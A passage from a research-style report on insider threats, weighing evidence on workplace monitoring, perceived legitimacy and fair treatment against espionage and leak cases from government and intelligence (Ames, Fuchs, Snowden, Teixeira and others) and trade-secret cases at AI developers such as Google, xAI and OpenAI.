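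Widespread workarounds also give a malicious insider cover. Kirlappos and Sasse write that treating trustworthy employees as suspects weakens detection, makes enforcement more expensive and leaves staff feeling that the company distrusts them. If employees at a developer with 1,000 staff borrowed accounts at the same rate as those interviewed, about 110 would do it. A recruited agent who did the same would be one of 111 people breaking the rule, the other 110 for innocent reasons.

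### How much monitoring backfires on average

The average effect of monitoring on misconduct appears to be small. A meta-analysis of electronic monitoring by Siegel, König and Lazar (2022) pooled 233 results from 70 samples. Counterproductive behaviour, which includes slacking, theft and sabotage, was slightly more common under monitoring. The correlation was about 0.1, which accounts for roughly 1% of the differences in this behaviour between employees. This does not suggest that monitoring usually makes staff behave much worse, but it is a poor result for a measure that companies often introduce to improve conduct.

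The average may conceal larger effects in both directions, depending on how the employer monitors. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers* (Ravid, White and colleagues, 2020) found that workers had more positive attitudes where monitoring was more transparent and less invasive. Monitoring with no explicit purpose did not improve performance. Monitored workers also reported more stress whatever form the monitoring took, so good design apparently reduces the harm without removing it.

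In a field experiment reported in Belot and Schröder's *The Spillover Effects of Monitoring*, monitoring improved the quality of people's work only when it came with harsh incentives. It made them substantially less punctual whether the incentives were harsh or mild, apparently because they were retaliating for the employer's distrust. However, monitoring did not affect theft, and about 10% of participants stole something whether or not they were monitored.

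### Support from the employer and insider incidents

If resentment makes some insiders dangerous, better treatment might prevent some incidents. In *The Critical Role of Positive Incentives for Reducing Insider Threats*, Moore, Perl and colleagues (2016) explored this idea for the Software Engineering Institute, a research centre at Carnegie Mellon University. They focused on perceived organisational support, which is an employee's belief that the organisation values their work, cares about their well-being and treats them fairly. Unlike perceived legitimacy, it doesn't involve a belief about who has the right to make rules.

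Moore and colleagues began with three cases of deliberate harm by insiders and used public sources to score each person's attitudes from −2 to +2. All three felt unsupported by their organisation. Two were disengaged from their work, and only one had poor relations with colleagues. But the researchers had chosen cases that involved disgruntled insiders, so the lack of perceived support was to be expected.

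In a survey, insider-threat specialists, one at each of 23 organisations, estimated how well supported and how fairly treated the staff felt, and how often digital theft and sabotage occurred. An organisation that scored one point higher on support scored about 1.04 points lower on such misbehaviour, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.41 to 2.71. For fairness, the difference was 0.35 points, with an interval from 0.12 to 0.78.

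Those intervals exclude zero, but the survey is weak evidence. A specialist who thinks badly of the employer may rate it poorly on everything, which would create the correlation even if support had no effect. Theft could also reduce support, if a company responds to it with measures that make everyone feel less supported. Only 22% of the respondents answered every question, and the researchers estimated the missing answers statistically. They recruited through an information-sharing group and state that their results do not generalise to other organisations.

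Moore and colleagues also simulated an organisation with about 1,000 employees, of whom about 150 were disgruntled at any time. They assumed that 0.2% of disgruntled employees would cause an incident each year, which gives six incidents in 20 years. When they halved the rate at which staff became dissatisfied and made dissatisfied staff recover 50% faster, incidents fell by half. This result follows from the assumptions, because the model includes only incidents caused by disgruntled employees, not those caused by, for example, a planted agent who enjoys the job.

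The researchers present positive incentives as an addition to controls. *Reducing insider risk through positive deterrence*, a later article that builds on their work, argues that an organisation that keeps strengthening command-and-control measures will eventually lose its employees' goodwill. The evidence on reactance and the compliance budget makes that plausible, but it doesn't show how far an organisation can strengthen these measures before that happens.

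### When monitoring is worth its cost

Some people misbehave when they think nobody is checking. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Rational Cheaters vs. Intrinsic Motivators* describes an experiment at a telemarketing company that paid bonuses for exceeding pledge targets and deducted any pledges it could not confirm. The company changed the number of bad calls it reported to employees, so that it seemed to be checking less than it was. Cheating rose, but a substantial number of employees did not cheat more when they had the chance.

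The economist James Rebitzer, one of the researchers, attributes that restraint to goodwill towards the employer, which strict monitoring may damage, according to MIT Sloan Management Review. The same system can therefore restrain one employee and alienate another, and an average across both would show very little effect. The effect of deterrence also depends on the motive for abuse. *Going Beyond Deterrence* (Burns, Roberts and colleagues, 2023) found that deterrence weakened the link between computer abuse and the prospect of gain, but not the link between abuse and motives such as anger.

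Monitoring might expose a recruited agent, who has no goodwill to lose. Whether that justifies annoying everyone else depends heavily on how many other people the company has to monitor. The table uses the same invented yearly chances of disclosure as before, 50% for the agent and 0.1% for each other person, and assumes that monitoring halves the agent's. It gives the resulting chance of at least one disclosure.

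| Illustrative case | Agent plus 1,000 others | Agent plus 50 others |
|---|---|---|
| No monitoring | 82% | 52% |
| Monitoring, with no resentment | 72% | 29% |
| Monitoring, with everyone else 20% more likely to disclose | 77% | 29% |

In a group of 1,000 people, monitoring would do more harm than good if it made employees other than the agent over 40% more likely to disclose the secret. In a group of 50, it would have to make them about nine times as likely to do so. If there is no agent to catch, monitoring that makes each employee 20% more likely to disclose the secret raises the chance of a disclosure from 63% to 70% in the larger group and from about 5% to 6% in the smaller one. A developer therefore has a much better case for closely monitoring the few people who look after model weights than for recording what everyone in the company types.

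How staff react to monitoring also depends on what the employer watches and whether staff have a say in it. In *Effects of computer surveillance on perceptions of privacy and procedural justice*, Alge (2001) hired temporary workers for computer tasks and varied the surveillance. Workers felt their privacy was less invaded and considered the procedure fairer when the monitoring covered only job-relevant activities and when they had some say in it. Alge measured opinions rather than misconduct, but the survey by Posey and colleagues linked monitoring to computer abuse through the same feelings of invasion and unfairness.

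A developer could apply this by logging access to sensitive files instead of every keystroke, and by consulting researchers about which files count as sensitive. It could also explain what it collects, why, and who may look at it. It would need to keep the alert settings secret, because an agent who knew exactly what triggers an alert would avoid triggering one, but most employees have no use for those settings.

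### Tracking disputes at xAI and Meta

In July 2025, Business Insider reported that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had told the tutors who help train its chatbot Grok to install tracking software, using their own computers if they had no company laptop. After some tutors objected, the company let those waiting for a work laptop delay the installation. Using a work laptop resolves objections to having the software on a personal computer, but not any objections to being monitored.

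Meta had a much larger dispute in 2026. In April it told employees that a tool called the Model Capability Initiative would record their keystrokes and mouse movements to teach AI models how people use computers. Security was not the aim, so the case is evidence about reactions to tracking but only indirect evidence about security rules. Employees could not opt out at first. Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026) reports that they worried the tool would capture passwords, immigration documents and credit card details, and that some feared they were training their own replacements. Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data* also suggests that the system might eventually replace them.

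By early June more than 1,500 employees had signed a petition against the programme. Meta then allowed employees to pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time or request an exemption, according to a memo seen by the BBC (Toohey, 2026, *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt*). The petitioners still wanted the company to scrap the tool, and the number of signatures eventually passed 1,800. The signatories were a small minority of Meta's tens of thousands of employees, but others may have agreed without signing, because it takes some nerve to sign a petition against one's employer.

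Later that month a Meta engineer discovered that people across the company could access the collected data, including private conversations. Washenko (2026) reported on 22 June, in *Meta is 'pausing' employee tracking program*, that Meta had paused the programme. Two months after the pause, the programme was still suspended, and Meta indicated that participation would be optional if it returned.

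No published evidence shows whether Meta's employees broke more rules or leaked more because of the tracking. The BBC obtained an internal memo about it, but journalists also obtain memos from companies whose staff are content. The case does show that the employees' main practical objection was correct. They had warned that the tool would gather sensitive information, and Meta then failed to protect what it gathered. A record of everything that staff type is worth stealing, especially if it contains their passwords. Anthropic will face the same problem with its planned central records of AI development work, because anyone who can search them could learn a great deal about how the company builds its models.

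## Why insiders in government and intelligence broke the rules

The third premise is that perceived legitimacy changes the conduct of the few people who would otherwise do serious harm. Cases of government spies and leakers test this premise better than surveys of ordinary staff, because investigators, courts and the offenders themselves have left detailed accounts of the offenders' actions and motives.

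### American and British case collections

*The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017) draws on press reports, books and other published sources to study 209 Americans who spied or tried to. It is part of a series by a research centre that works on personnel security for the US Department of Defense. Most of these people passed, or meant to pass, national defence information to a foreign government. The rest include people who leaked to the press, broke export controls or stole trade secrets for another country.

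Many of them had several motives. The table, calculated from Herbig's counts, gives the percentage of people in each period for whom each motive played any part.

| Motive | Began 1947–79 (68 people) | Began 1980–89 (74 people) | Began 1990–2015 (67 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | 60% | 78% | 55% |
| Loyalty to another country or cause | 25% | 24% | 45% |
| Disgruntlement | 25% | 30% | 30% |
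| Wish to please someone | 9% | 16% | 33% |
| Wish for recognition | 3% | 9% | 27% |
| Thrills | 15% | 14% | 7% |
| Coercion | 10% | 3% | 3% |

Money is still the most common motive, but no longer by a wide margin. It was the only or main motive for 63% of those who began offending in the 1980s and 37% of those who began later. Between the same two groups, the share motivated only or mainly by loyalty to another country or cause rose from 18% to 35%. Herbig thinks easier travel and communication have strengthened foreign ties, but adds that the study now covers more kinds of offence, so part of the rise may reflect which cases were included.

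Disgruntlement is the motive that fairer rules could most plausibly reduce. Herbig defines it as feelings of betrayal, disappointment or resentment, usually about treatment at work. It played some part for 59 of the 209 people (28%), but it was the only motive for just 11 and the main one for another 16. If fair treatment had prevented every such grievance and changed nothing else, it would have removed the main motive of 27 people (13%). The true effect might be larger, because a grievance can finally push someone already in debt to act. Herbig describes many cases as having two stages, in which a problem grows over months and then an event triggers the act. Conflicts at work or elsewhere and sudden financial crises were each the trigger for 16 people, although the sources often mention no trigger.

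None of these categories covers what spies thought of the rules. A person who sold secrets to pay a debt may have believed all along that the government was entitled to keep them. It is hard to say whether better treatment would have strengthened that belief enough to prevent the sale.

Of the people who began spying after 1990, 60% volunteered and 40% were recruited. Relatives or friends did 40% of the recruiting, so foreign intelligence services recruited only about a quarter of the whole group. A volunteer decides to spy before any foreign officer gets involved, which gives the employer some time to influence the decision.

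British evidence supports the same conclusion. In 2013 the Centre for the Protection of National Infrastructure (CPNI), then the government's adviser on protective security, published a study of insider acts in Britain and overseas. The study examined why the acts happened and what could have prevented them, according to CPNI's *Reducing Insider Risk*. The *Personnel Security Maturity Model*, from CPNI's successor, the National Protective Security Authority (NPSA), reports that people who had no malicious intent when they joined, but whose loyalties later changed, carried out 75% of the acts. Many had worked for the organisation for years before acting. The figure includes both people who acted on their own initiative and people whom an outsider recruited after they joined, but it means that people who joined intending harm carried out at most a quarter of the acts.

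The British study also found failings by employers. Some had not regularly used their own technical or financial audits, which could have revealed odd behaviour. In others, one department knew about a problem and did not tell the rest, which let the insider carry on for longer. Unlike better auditing, sharing concerns between departments depends on people's goodwill.

The share of insiders with a grievance depends heavily on which cases a researcher collects. Carnegie Mellon University's *Malicious Insiders by Motive, Collusion, Recruitment, and Disgruntlement* (2017) covers about 1,100 people. Outsiders recruited or induced 14% of them, and only 4.6% showed signs of disgruntlement, compared with 28% in Herbig's study. Much of the gap is probably because the studies cover different offences and define disgruntlement differently. Neither figure is a good estimate of how many thefts an AI developer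 could prevent by treating staff better.

### The critical path

Most people who come to resent their employer never betray it. In *Application of the Critical-Path Method to Evaluate Insider Risks*, a 2015 article in a CIA journal, Shaw and Sellers describe the "critical path", a sequence of four steps that a few of them go through before committing a hostile act.

1. The person brings a predisposition to the job, such as a drinking problem, a habit of breaking rules, great difficulty in getting on with others, or contacts with an adversary.
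2. Stress at work, at home or over money puts pressure on that weakness.
3. The person behaves in ways that worry others, for instance by quarrelling with colleagues or breaking security rules.
4. The organisation responds badly, either by doing nothing or by acting so harshly that it makes matters worse.

Shaw and Sellers cite a 2010 study in which 78% of the insiders had at least one bad experience at work, such as a poor performance review, before they contacted a foreign government. By the time they handed over secrets, 92% had. Employers had noticed worrying behaviour in 80% of them. Very few employees go through all the steps that lead to such an act, and help at the right moment can stop a person from going further.

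Perceived legitimacy has its clearest role in the fourth step. One company dismissed its chief information officer for using his position to read executives' messages. Several years later he hacked into its systems, and after his capture he said he did it because security staff had treated him rudely and humiliated him. A more respectful dismissal might have prevented the hacking, but not the snooping for which he was dismissed. NPSA, which teaches a version of the same model, adds that a bad response feeds back into the sequence as a new source of stress. NPSA's *Personnel Security* (2015) lists ineffective grievance procedures among the factors that make an insider act more likely.

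A lenient response can do as much harm as a harsh one. NPSA warns that an organisation that never investigates or disciplines anyone can teach its staff to disregard security. Shaw and Sellers give the example of Chelsea Manning, the US Army analyst who sent hundreds of thousands of documents to WikiLeaks in 2010. After a violent episode, the Army demoted Manning and took away her weapon but left her access to classified material in place. She had already sent WikiLeaks most of the documents by then, so revoking her access would not have prevented most of the leak.

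The model is easier to apply after a betrayal than before one. Extreme shyness and bullying both count as predispositions, and a company's response can count as a failure because it was too weak or too strong, so almost any offender's history will fit. Shaw and Sellers acknowledge that researchers have not established whether such methods can predict who will do harm, and they propose testing whether the steps happen in the expected order. They are less cautious when they state that "normal and well-adjusted people do not commit hostile insider acts". That claim hardly allows for someone who has no particular personal problem but thinks keeping the secret is wrong.

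### Ames and the spies who wanted money

Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who worked on Soviet counterintelligence, went to the Soviet embassy in Washington in April 1985 and offered information for $50,000, which he needed to pay his debts. Within two months he had told the Soviets the identities of most of the important Soviet citizens secretly working for the United States. The Soviet authorities executed at least ten of them. Ames spied for nine years and received more than $2 million.

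When he pleaded guilty in 1994, Ames attacked the legitimacy of the espionage business, telling the court it was a "self-serving sham" run by careerists. But Herbig warns that spies tend to justify themselves after their arrest, and that evidence from the time of the crime is more reliable. In 1985 Ames had asked for a specific sum. He later explained why the money appealed to him: "It said Rick Ames was not a failure." Herbig also cites a psychiatrist who interviewed three other spies and concluded that an unbearable sense of failure underlay their wish for money. An employer can affect whether people feel like failures, but mostly through how their careers go rather than how fair its security rules are.

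Ordinary checks would probably have done more. Ames had a long record of alcohol-related violations from before and after he joined the CIA, as Shaw and Sellers note, but the agency kept promoting him to sensitive work. In 1989 he paid $540,000 in cash for a house, far more than his salary could explain. A colleague noticed and reported him that year, but the inquiry moved slowly. Ames passed a second lie-detector test in 1991, and the FBI did not arrest him until February 1994. The colleague did what protection depends on under the first premise, but the CIA failed to make good use of her report.

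Fear of punishment does not always stop a spy. An FBI camera hidden in a rental car filmed Gregg Bergersen, a Pentagon weapons analyst, sharing a classified report with a businessman named Tai Shen Kuo, who put folded banknotes in Bergersen's shirt pocket. Bergersen said he would go to jail if anyone found out, but he went ahead because he expected nobody to notice.

Kuo first paid for meals, outings and gambling trips to Las Vegas, and hinted at a well-paid partnership after Bergersen left the government. He then asked for unclassified reports, and only later for secret ones. Bergersen believed the material was going to Taiwan, but Kuo worked for a Chinese intelligence officer. Unlike someone who joins an organisation in order to betray it, Bergersen did little for months that he could not have admitted. If he had thought a rule on reporting gifts and foreign contacts deserved to be followed,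 he might have mentioned Kuo to someone while it was still easy. Perceived legitimacy could matter at that stage, although his gambling habit gave him strong reasons to keep quiet.

### Two physicists at Los Alamos

Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall each gave the Soviet Union the design principles of the plutonium bomb while they worked at Los Alamos, the wartime American laboratory in New Mexico. Neither knew about the other, so Soviet scientists could check the two accounts against each other.

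The laboratory belonged to the Manhattan Project, whose military head, General Leslie Groves, insisted on strict compartmentalisation. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's scientific director, persuaded Groves to let scientists inside Los Alamos discuss their work across groups, because they could not solve the problems otherwise. This gave both spies a wider view than strict rules would have allowed. Tighter compartments would have only partly limited the damage, because Fuchs did calculations for the bomb's central mechanism and Hall ran experiments on it, so both needed to know some of the most valuable secrets.

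Klaus Fuchs had joined the German Communist Party as a student and fled to Britain after the Nazis took power. He began passing information to the Soviet Union in 1941, soon after he joined the British bomb project and three years before he reached Los Alamos. In his confession of January 1950, he said he had believed that the Western Allies were letting Germany and the Soviet Union fight each other to death. He showed no sign of a grievance about how his employers ran security or treated him, but he denied their right to keep the work from a country he trusted more than theirs. Treating him more courteously or consulting him would not have changed that view in 1941.

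Fuchs's confession does contain one piece of evidence for the third premise. He said friendships with his British colleagues and growing doubts about Soviet policy had led him to hold some information back, and he broke off contact in 1949. Belonging to a decent institution may have slowly weakened his commitment. But by then the Soviet Union had been using his reports for years.

Vetting was the control most likely to have stopped Fuchs. The British security service had received reports that he was a Communist but cleared him, partly because the project needed physicists, and the Americans relied on the British clearance.

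Hall was 19 when he approached Soviet representatives in New York in October 1944. In a statement published in 1997, he said he had feared an American monopoly of nuclear weapons after the war. He did not do it for money, and he fits the critical path poorly because his main objection to the project was political. The FBI identified him from decoded Soviet cables and questioned him in 1951, but using the cables in court would have revealed that the Americans could read them, and prosecutors never charged him.

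A better way to object might not have changed Hall's mind. Other scientists on the project objected from within. In June 1945 a group in Chicago sent the government a report warning of a nuclear arms race, and in July, 70 scientists signed a petition on moral limits to using the bomb. Neither changed the government's plans. Hall had acted months earlier, but even if these channels had existed in 1944, they would have let him make his case without giving him the outcome he wanted.

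The physicist Joseph Rotblat went further than the petitioners and left Los Alamos at the end of 1944, once he learned that Germany was not close to building a bomb. His objection to the work was at least as serious as Hall's, but he did not give away the project's secrets. Someone can therefore reject an organisation's purpose and still respect its secrecy, as the distinction between judging a purpose and judging a rule suggests. One example is not enough to show why the two men chose differently.

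### Schulte's quarrel at the CIA

Joshua Schulte wrote hacking tools for the CIA. In 2015 and 2016 he fell out with a colleague, whom he accused of threatening to kill him. Managers looked into the complaint and moved both men to other desks. Schulte thought the managers had treated him unfairly and said so repeatedly. The managers also removed his administrator's rights over a project he no longer worked on, and he gave the rights back to himself. Prosecutors showed that in April 2016 he used access he still had to copy the system's backups, then deleted records of what he had done. WikiLeaks began publishing the material in March 2017 under the name Vault 7. Schulte denied being the source, but a jury convicted him in 2022. In 2024 a judge sentenced him to 40 years in prison for the leak and other offences, including possession of child sexual abuse images.

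Of the six people compared here, Schulte is the one fairer treatment could most plausibly have stopped. He seems to have had no political objection to the CIA's hacking, and he was not selling anything. He was angry about one dispute and how his managers had handled it. But they had investigated his complaint and acted on it, and a reasonable observer might call the result fair. Some people see any decision that goes against them as an insult. A patient explanation from someone senior might have calmed him, as the president's long meeting apparently calmed the workers at Greenberg's Plant A, or it might have given him another grievance.

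Technical controls would have enforced the rules more reliably. An internal CIA task force reported in October 2017 that day-to-day security in the unit had become "woefully lax". Most of its sensitive tools were not kept in separate compartments, staff shared administrator passwords, there were no effective controls on removable drives, and old data stayed available to users indefinitely. The system that held the tools did not monitor what users did, so the CIA learned of the theft only when WikiLeaks announced it nearly a year later. The task force could only estimate that the thief had taken between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes. It added that if a hostile state had received the material and had not published it, the agency might still not have known about the theft.

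The task force blamed a culture that had valued creativity and collaboration above security. Some of the failures it described, such as shared passwords, depended on how staff behaved, but nobody seems to have shared passwords out of resentment. The unit's engineers built tools for breaking into networks and had not yet secured their own. Before he left, Schulte complained that managers had ignored his warnings about weak security. He was not a neutral witness, but the task force agreed with him on this point.

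The most useful lesson for an AI developer is to act promptly when an insider restores access that managers have removed. Managers knew by early April 2016 that Schulte was angry and that he had restored access they had taken away. Removing all his remaining permissions immediately would have taken little effort and required no judgement about his character. It might have made him angrier, but that would have mattered less once he could no longer reach the backups.

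### Snowden and the surveillance programmes

Edward Snowden, a contractor at the National Security Agency (NSA) in Hawaii, gave journalists a large collection of secret documents in 2013. They revealed, among other things, that the agency was collecting records of most Americans' phone calls. According to Corporate Compliance Insights, Snowden has said that he gradually became disillusioned with the agency's programmes and frustrated that people ignored his ethical concerns.

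Snowden objected that the secrecy rules were illegitimate, not that they were inconvenient or that his managers had applied them unevenly. He argued that the government had exceeded its constitutional powers and therefore had no right to hide what it was doing. He was partly right about the law. In 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that Congress had never authorised the phone-records programme, and Congress replaced it a month later. But many of the documents he took dealt with foreign intelligence and had nothing to do with Americans' privacy, so his objection cannot justify everything he copied.

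Snowden says he raised his concerns with more than ten officials before he leaked documents, but this is still disputed. The NSA released one email, from April 2013, in which he asked its lawyers whether presidential orders could override laws, and said it had found no complaint from him. The intelligence committee of the House of Representatives concluded in 2016 that he had not used any of the official channels. It also said that he began copying documents on a large scale in July 2012, about two weeks after managers reprimanded him over a quarrel about a software update. If the committee is right, he started because of a grievance at work and objected on principle only later.

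The two accounts are partly compatible. Conversations with colleagues leave no record, so the lack of a formal complaint does not show that Snowden kept silent. He could also have both resented his managers and believed that a programme was illegal. Snowden has said he distrusted the official channels because of what happened to Thomas Drake, an NSA official who complained internally and to Congress before he spoke to a reporter. Prosecutors charged Drake under the Espionage Act, but their case collapsed in 2011. As a contractor, Snowden also had weaker protection against retaliation than a government employee.

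A channel that staff trusted might have delayed Snowden, but it probably would not have satisfied him. Officials could only have told him that a secret court had approved the phone-records programme, which was true, but he objected partly to that secret approval. Changing the programme, or giving an honest public account of it, would have been more likely to satisfy him. The third premise may therefore hold for people like Snowden only if a developer is willing to change what it keeps secret, not just how it explains the secrecy.

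The NSA's controls were weak at the Hawaii site where Snowden worked. As a systems administrator, he could reach files he had no need to read, and the site had not yet installed the agency's newer software for detecting the kind of copying he did. According to an NSA memo, a civilian colleague typed a password into Snowden's computer at his request, and Snowden captured it. Snowden has denied tricking colleagues into giving him their passwords. After the leak, the NSA began to require two people for certain administrator tasks.

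### Teixeira and the colleagues who noticed

Jack Teixeira, who maintained computer systems for an intelligence unit of the Massachusetts Air National Guard, posted secret documents to friends in private groups on Discord, a chat service popular with gamers. He was 21 when the FBI arrested him in April 2023, and a judge later sentenced him to 15 years in prison. He seems to have wanted to inform and impress his friends. He was not trying to expose wrongdoing, and nobody paid him. In messages that prosecutors quoted, he told his friends that he was breaking disclosure rules and did not care what he was allowed to share.

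That suggests he saw no legitimacy at all in the rules, but not that he thought them unfair, since he expressed contempt for them without giving any grievance. A better explanation of why the documents were secret might have persuaded him, because he apparently had no wish to help a foreign state. It might also have failed, because he had already completed the usual training and his friends rewarded him with attention every day.

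Perceived legitimacy mattered more among the people around Teixeira. The Air Force's inspector general reported in December 2023 that supervisors had caught him looking at intelligence he did not need, and once taking notes on it. They told him to stop, but he continued. Some members of the unit knew of as many as four such incidents. A few who knew more deliberately withheld some of it from security officials, partly because they feared the officials would overreact. The inspector general concluded that if any of them had come forward, the leaks would probably have ended several months earlier. The Air Force disciplined 15 people.

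Teixeira's colleagues did not trust the security office to respond in proportion, so they withheld what it most needed to know. This is the best evidence in any of the six cases for a link between legitimacy and protection. Other failures contributed. The unit had encouraged its technical staff to attend intelligence briefings to understand the purpose of their work, which made it harder to distinguish what they needed to know from what merely interested them. Night crews worked with little supervision, and nobody checked what they printed.

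Reluctance to report is common even where no friendship is involved. For *Economic Espionage*, researchers at MITRE, an American non-profit that does research for the government, sent employees three increasingly explicit messages modelled on real approaches by foreign recruiters. Employees reported no more than 39% of these incidents. They only had to report a stranger, and reporting a colleague is presumably harder. It is unclear how much reporting schemes achieve. Holden, Munro and colleagues (2025), who interviewed people at 16 financial firms about reporting co-workers, describe the earlier evidence as sparse and unconvincing. Tips do help catch spies, making up 22% of the known methods of detection that Herbig counted for people who began spying after 1990, although a tip can also come from someone outside the workplace.

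### The people missing from the case files

Case collections include only people who broke the rules and were caught, which limits what they can show about causes. In Herbig's study, 28% of the offenders had a grievance, but that figure is hard to interpret without knowing how common grievances were among colleagues who stayed loyal.

If 15% of comparable staff were disgruntled, as Moore and colleagues assumed in their simulation, disgruntled employees would have been about 2.2 times as likely to spy as everyone else. If 30% were disgruntled, they would have been slightly less likely to spy than everyone else, and the grievances in the case files would not help explain why people betray their employers. The finding that 92% of insiders had a bad experience at work before they handed over secrets has the same problem, because most loyal employees will also have had one over a career of ten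 or twenty years.

Case collections also leave out thefts that never happened. An employee who considers selling a secret and decides against it leaves no case file, whether because of respect for the rule, fear of prison or a locked cabinet. The collections therefore make all three protections look weaker than they are, and they cannot show which one stopped more people. The strong form of the claim about legitimacy depends on that comparison.

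The collection may also leave out the most skilful spies. Herbig found that the authorities intercepted a quarter of the recent offenders before they could pass anything on, so the collection includes many who were bad at spying. A planted agent who never attracted attention would not appear in it, and if such agents are common, the British figure of 75% overstates the share of insiders who were loyal when they joined.

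Researchers need a comparison group; studying more offenders alone would not help much. They could match each offender with several employees who had the same job, access and length of service, then compare what both groups had said about the rules before the offence, for instance in staff surveys or formal complaints. Governments hold records that might make this possible. Even then, the number of offenders would be small, and people planning a betrayal would have had good reason to hide their opinions.

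### Which insiders legitimacy could affect

Given those limits, the cases support the third premise much more for some kinds of insider than for others, and it is most plausible for aggrieved employees. Schulte and the dismissed information officer both blamed how their employers had treated them, and Greenberg's experiment independently suggests that considerate treatment reduces retaliation. But people like Schulte may not recognise fair treatment, so a developer should restrict angry employees' access as well as listen to them.

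People who disclose secrets for reasons of conscience also respond to legitimacy, but often not the kind a security team can provide. Snowden and Hall objected to what their governments were doing or might do, and courteous security procedures would not have resolved that objection. An AI developer has more influence over such people if it can change the policy they object to. It has very little influence over someone like Fuchs, whose main loyalty was already elsewhere when he was hired.

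There is only weak evidence that self-interested thieves break rules because they see them as illegitimate. Ames needed money. Teixeira wanted admiration, so he fits this category only loosely. Both men showed contempt for their employers' rules, but neither seems to have acted because of it. Financial checks, narrower access and prompt action on warnings had a better chance of stopping them than efforts to make the rules seem more legitimate.

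Fair treatment is unlikely to change a planted agent's mind. It is more likely to influence someone recruited after joining, because recruitment usually involves a period of small favours during which they could still report the contact. Careless workers hardly appear in these collections of espionage cases, because espionage requires intent, so surveys of ordinary staff remain the better guide to them.

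Perceived legitimacy can also help against any of these insiders by leading colleagues to report them, as it might have done in Teixeira's unit. The Ames case shows that such reports help only if the employer acts on them.

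## Insider cases and security disputes at AI developers

Governments have decades of case files on spies and leakers, but AI developers have few public cases. Most of the evidence comes from prosecutions and lawsuits, where courts must decide what a person did and intended but seldom need to know what they thought of their employer's rules. Three of the best-documented cases concern Linwei Ding at Google, Xuechen Li at xAI and Abdulrahman Alfozan at OpenAI. Only Ding's has led to a conviction.

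### Linwei Ding at Google

Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. From May 2022 to April 2023, he copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential documents to a personal online account, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). The documents described the hardware and software that let Google's data centres train large AI models, and some were chip blueprints, as Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports. Such documents could help a competitor train its own models.

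Google took about 19 months to discover these uploads. According to the March 2024 indictment, the company noticed a later upload in December 2023, and an investigator questioned Ding about it. He said he had wanted a record of his own work and had no plans to leave. He then signed a statement that he had deleted any confidential material, without mentioning the earlier uploads. Google searched his past activity only after he resigned and it learned that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the head of a new company. The signed statement failed as a control because it relied on the honesty of the person under suspicion.

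According to the indictment, another employee helped to hide Ding's absence by scanning his badge at a Google entrance on three days in December 2023, while Ding was in China. The badge reader could not identify the person holding the badge. The colleague may have thought the favour harmless, but refusing such favours is one of the protective acts described in the first premise.

In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts because prosecutors had not shown that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government. The theft convictions stand, and each carries up to ten years in prison. The court scheduled his sentencing for 1 September, and by 19 October he was appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned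 over US AI trade-secret theft*. The US government has also sanctioned his company, as well as an investment firm that supports Chinese start-ups and three of that firm's affiliates.

Ding's motive appears to have been commercial. He began copying documents while a young Chinese technology company was trying to recruit him, and it later offered to make him its chief technology officer. He then founded his own company and told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. Prosecutors also cited his application to a talent programme run by the city of Shanghai, in which he said he would help China build world-class computing power. An entrepreneur might write that to win a grant. The judge did not think the evidence as a whole proved that he intended to help the Chinese state.

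No public evidence suggests that Ding resented Google or thought its secrecy rules were unfair, so better treatment probably would not have stopped him. Better monitoring might have. According to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*, the judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". It still went unnoticed for more than a year and a half.

### xAI's suit against Xuechen Li

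In August 2025 xAI sued Li, an engineer who had helped develop its chatbot Grok. Its complaint alleges that Li accepted a job at OpenAI, sold about $7 million of xAI shares and, in late July, copied confidential files from his work laptop to a personal device. He resigned three days later. xAI says it discovered the copying about two weeks after that, when it reviewed logs from its security software, and that Li admitted at a meeting that he had taken files and tried to hide it.

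In early September 2025 a federal judge temporarily barred Li from working on generative AI at OpenAI. The order was meant to protect xAI's information while the case continued, and did not decide whether the allegations were true. Later that month xAI also sued OpenAI, accusing it of hiring xAI's staff to obtain trade secrets. OpenAI denied the accusation. In February 2026 the judge dismissed the first version of that suit because xAI had not described any misconduct by OpenAI itself, but she allowed xAI to amend it.

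If xAI's account is right, its logging detected the copying only after it had happened. Many companies restrict employees' access when they resign, but that would not have stopped someone who copied files three days earlier. An automatic block on unusually large transfers would have been more likely to prevent the copying.

The complaint contains little about what Li thought of xAI's rules, but the timing suggests a weakness in relying on perceived legitimacy. Employees may follow a rule because they accept the company's right to make it, but feel less bound by it after deciding to leave. Technology workers in California change employers often, and state law forbids most contracts that would stop them from joining a competitor. They may lawfully take their general skills with them, but it can be hard to separate those skills from the employer's secrets. Employees may also feel that code they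 wrote partly belongs to them. Ding told Google that he was keeping a record of his own work. That was a convenient excuse, but other employees may sincerely believe they are entitled to such a record.

Clearly explaining what departing staff may keep could help those employees. It would probably do less for someone who hid what they had copied, as xAI alleges Li did, because hiding it suggests they already knew the rule.

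### Abdulrahman Alfozan at OpenAI

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found a small audio recorder hidden in toilet paper behind a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. Prosecutors accuse Alfozan, a Saudi engineer who had worked at OpenAI since July 2025, of planting it about two days earlier, according to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). Executives used the room to discuss unpublished research, product plans and dealings with governments, and Alfozan was not authorized to attend those meetings.

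*FBI says an OpenAI engineer used his wife's AI chatbot* (Gioino, 2026) reports the FBI's allegation that, about six weeks before staff found the device, Alfozan asked one of OpenAI's internal AI tools which meeting rooms held six or more people and where executives met outside partners. Cameras elsewhere in the offices placed him near the room on ten days in September, but the room itself had no camera. OpenAI installed one after the discovery, and on 5 October it filmed him checking behind the television.

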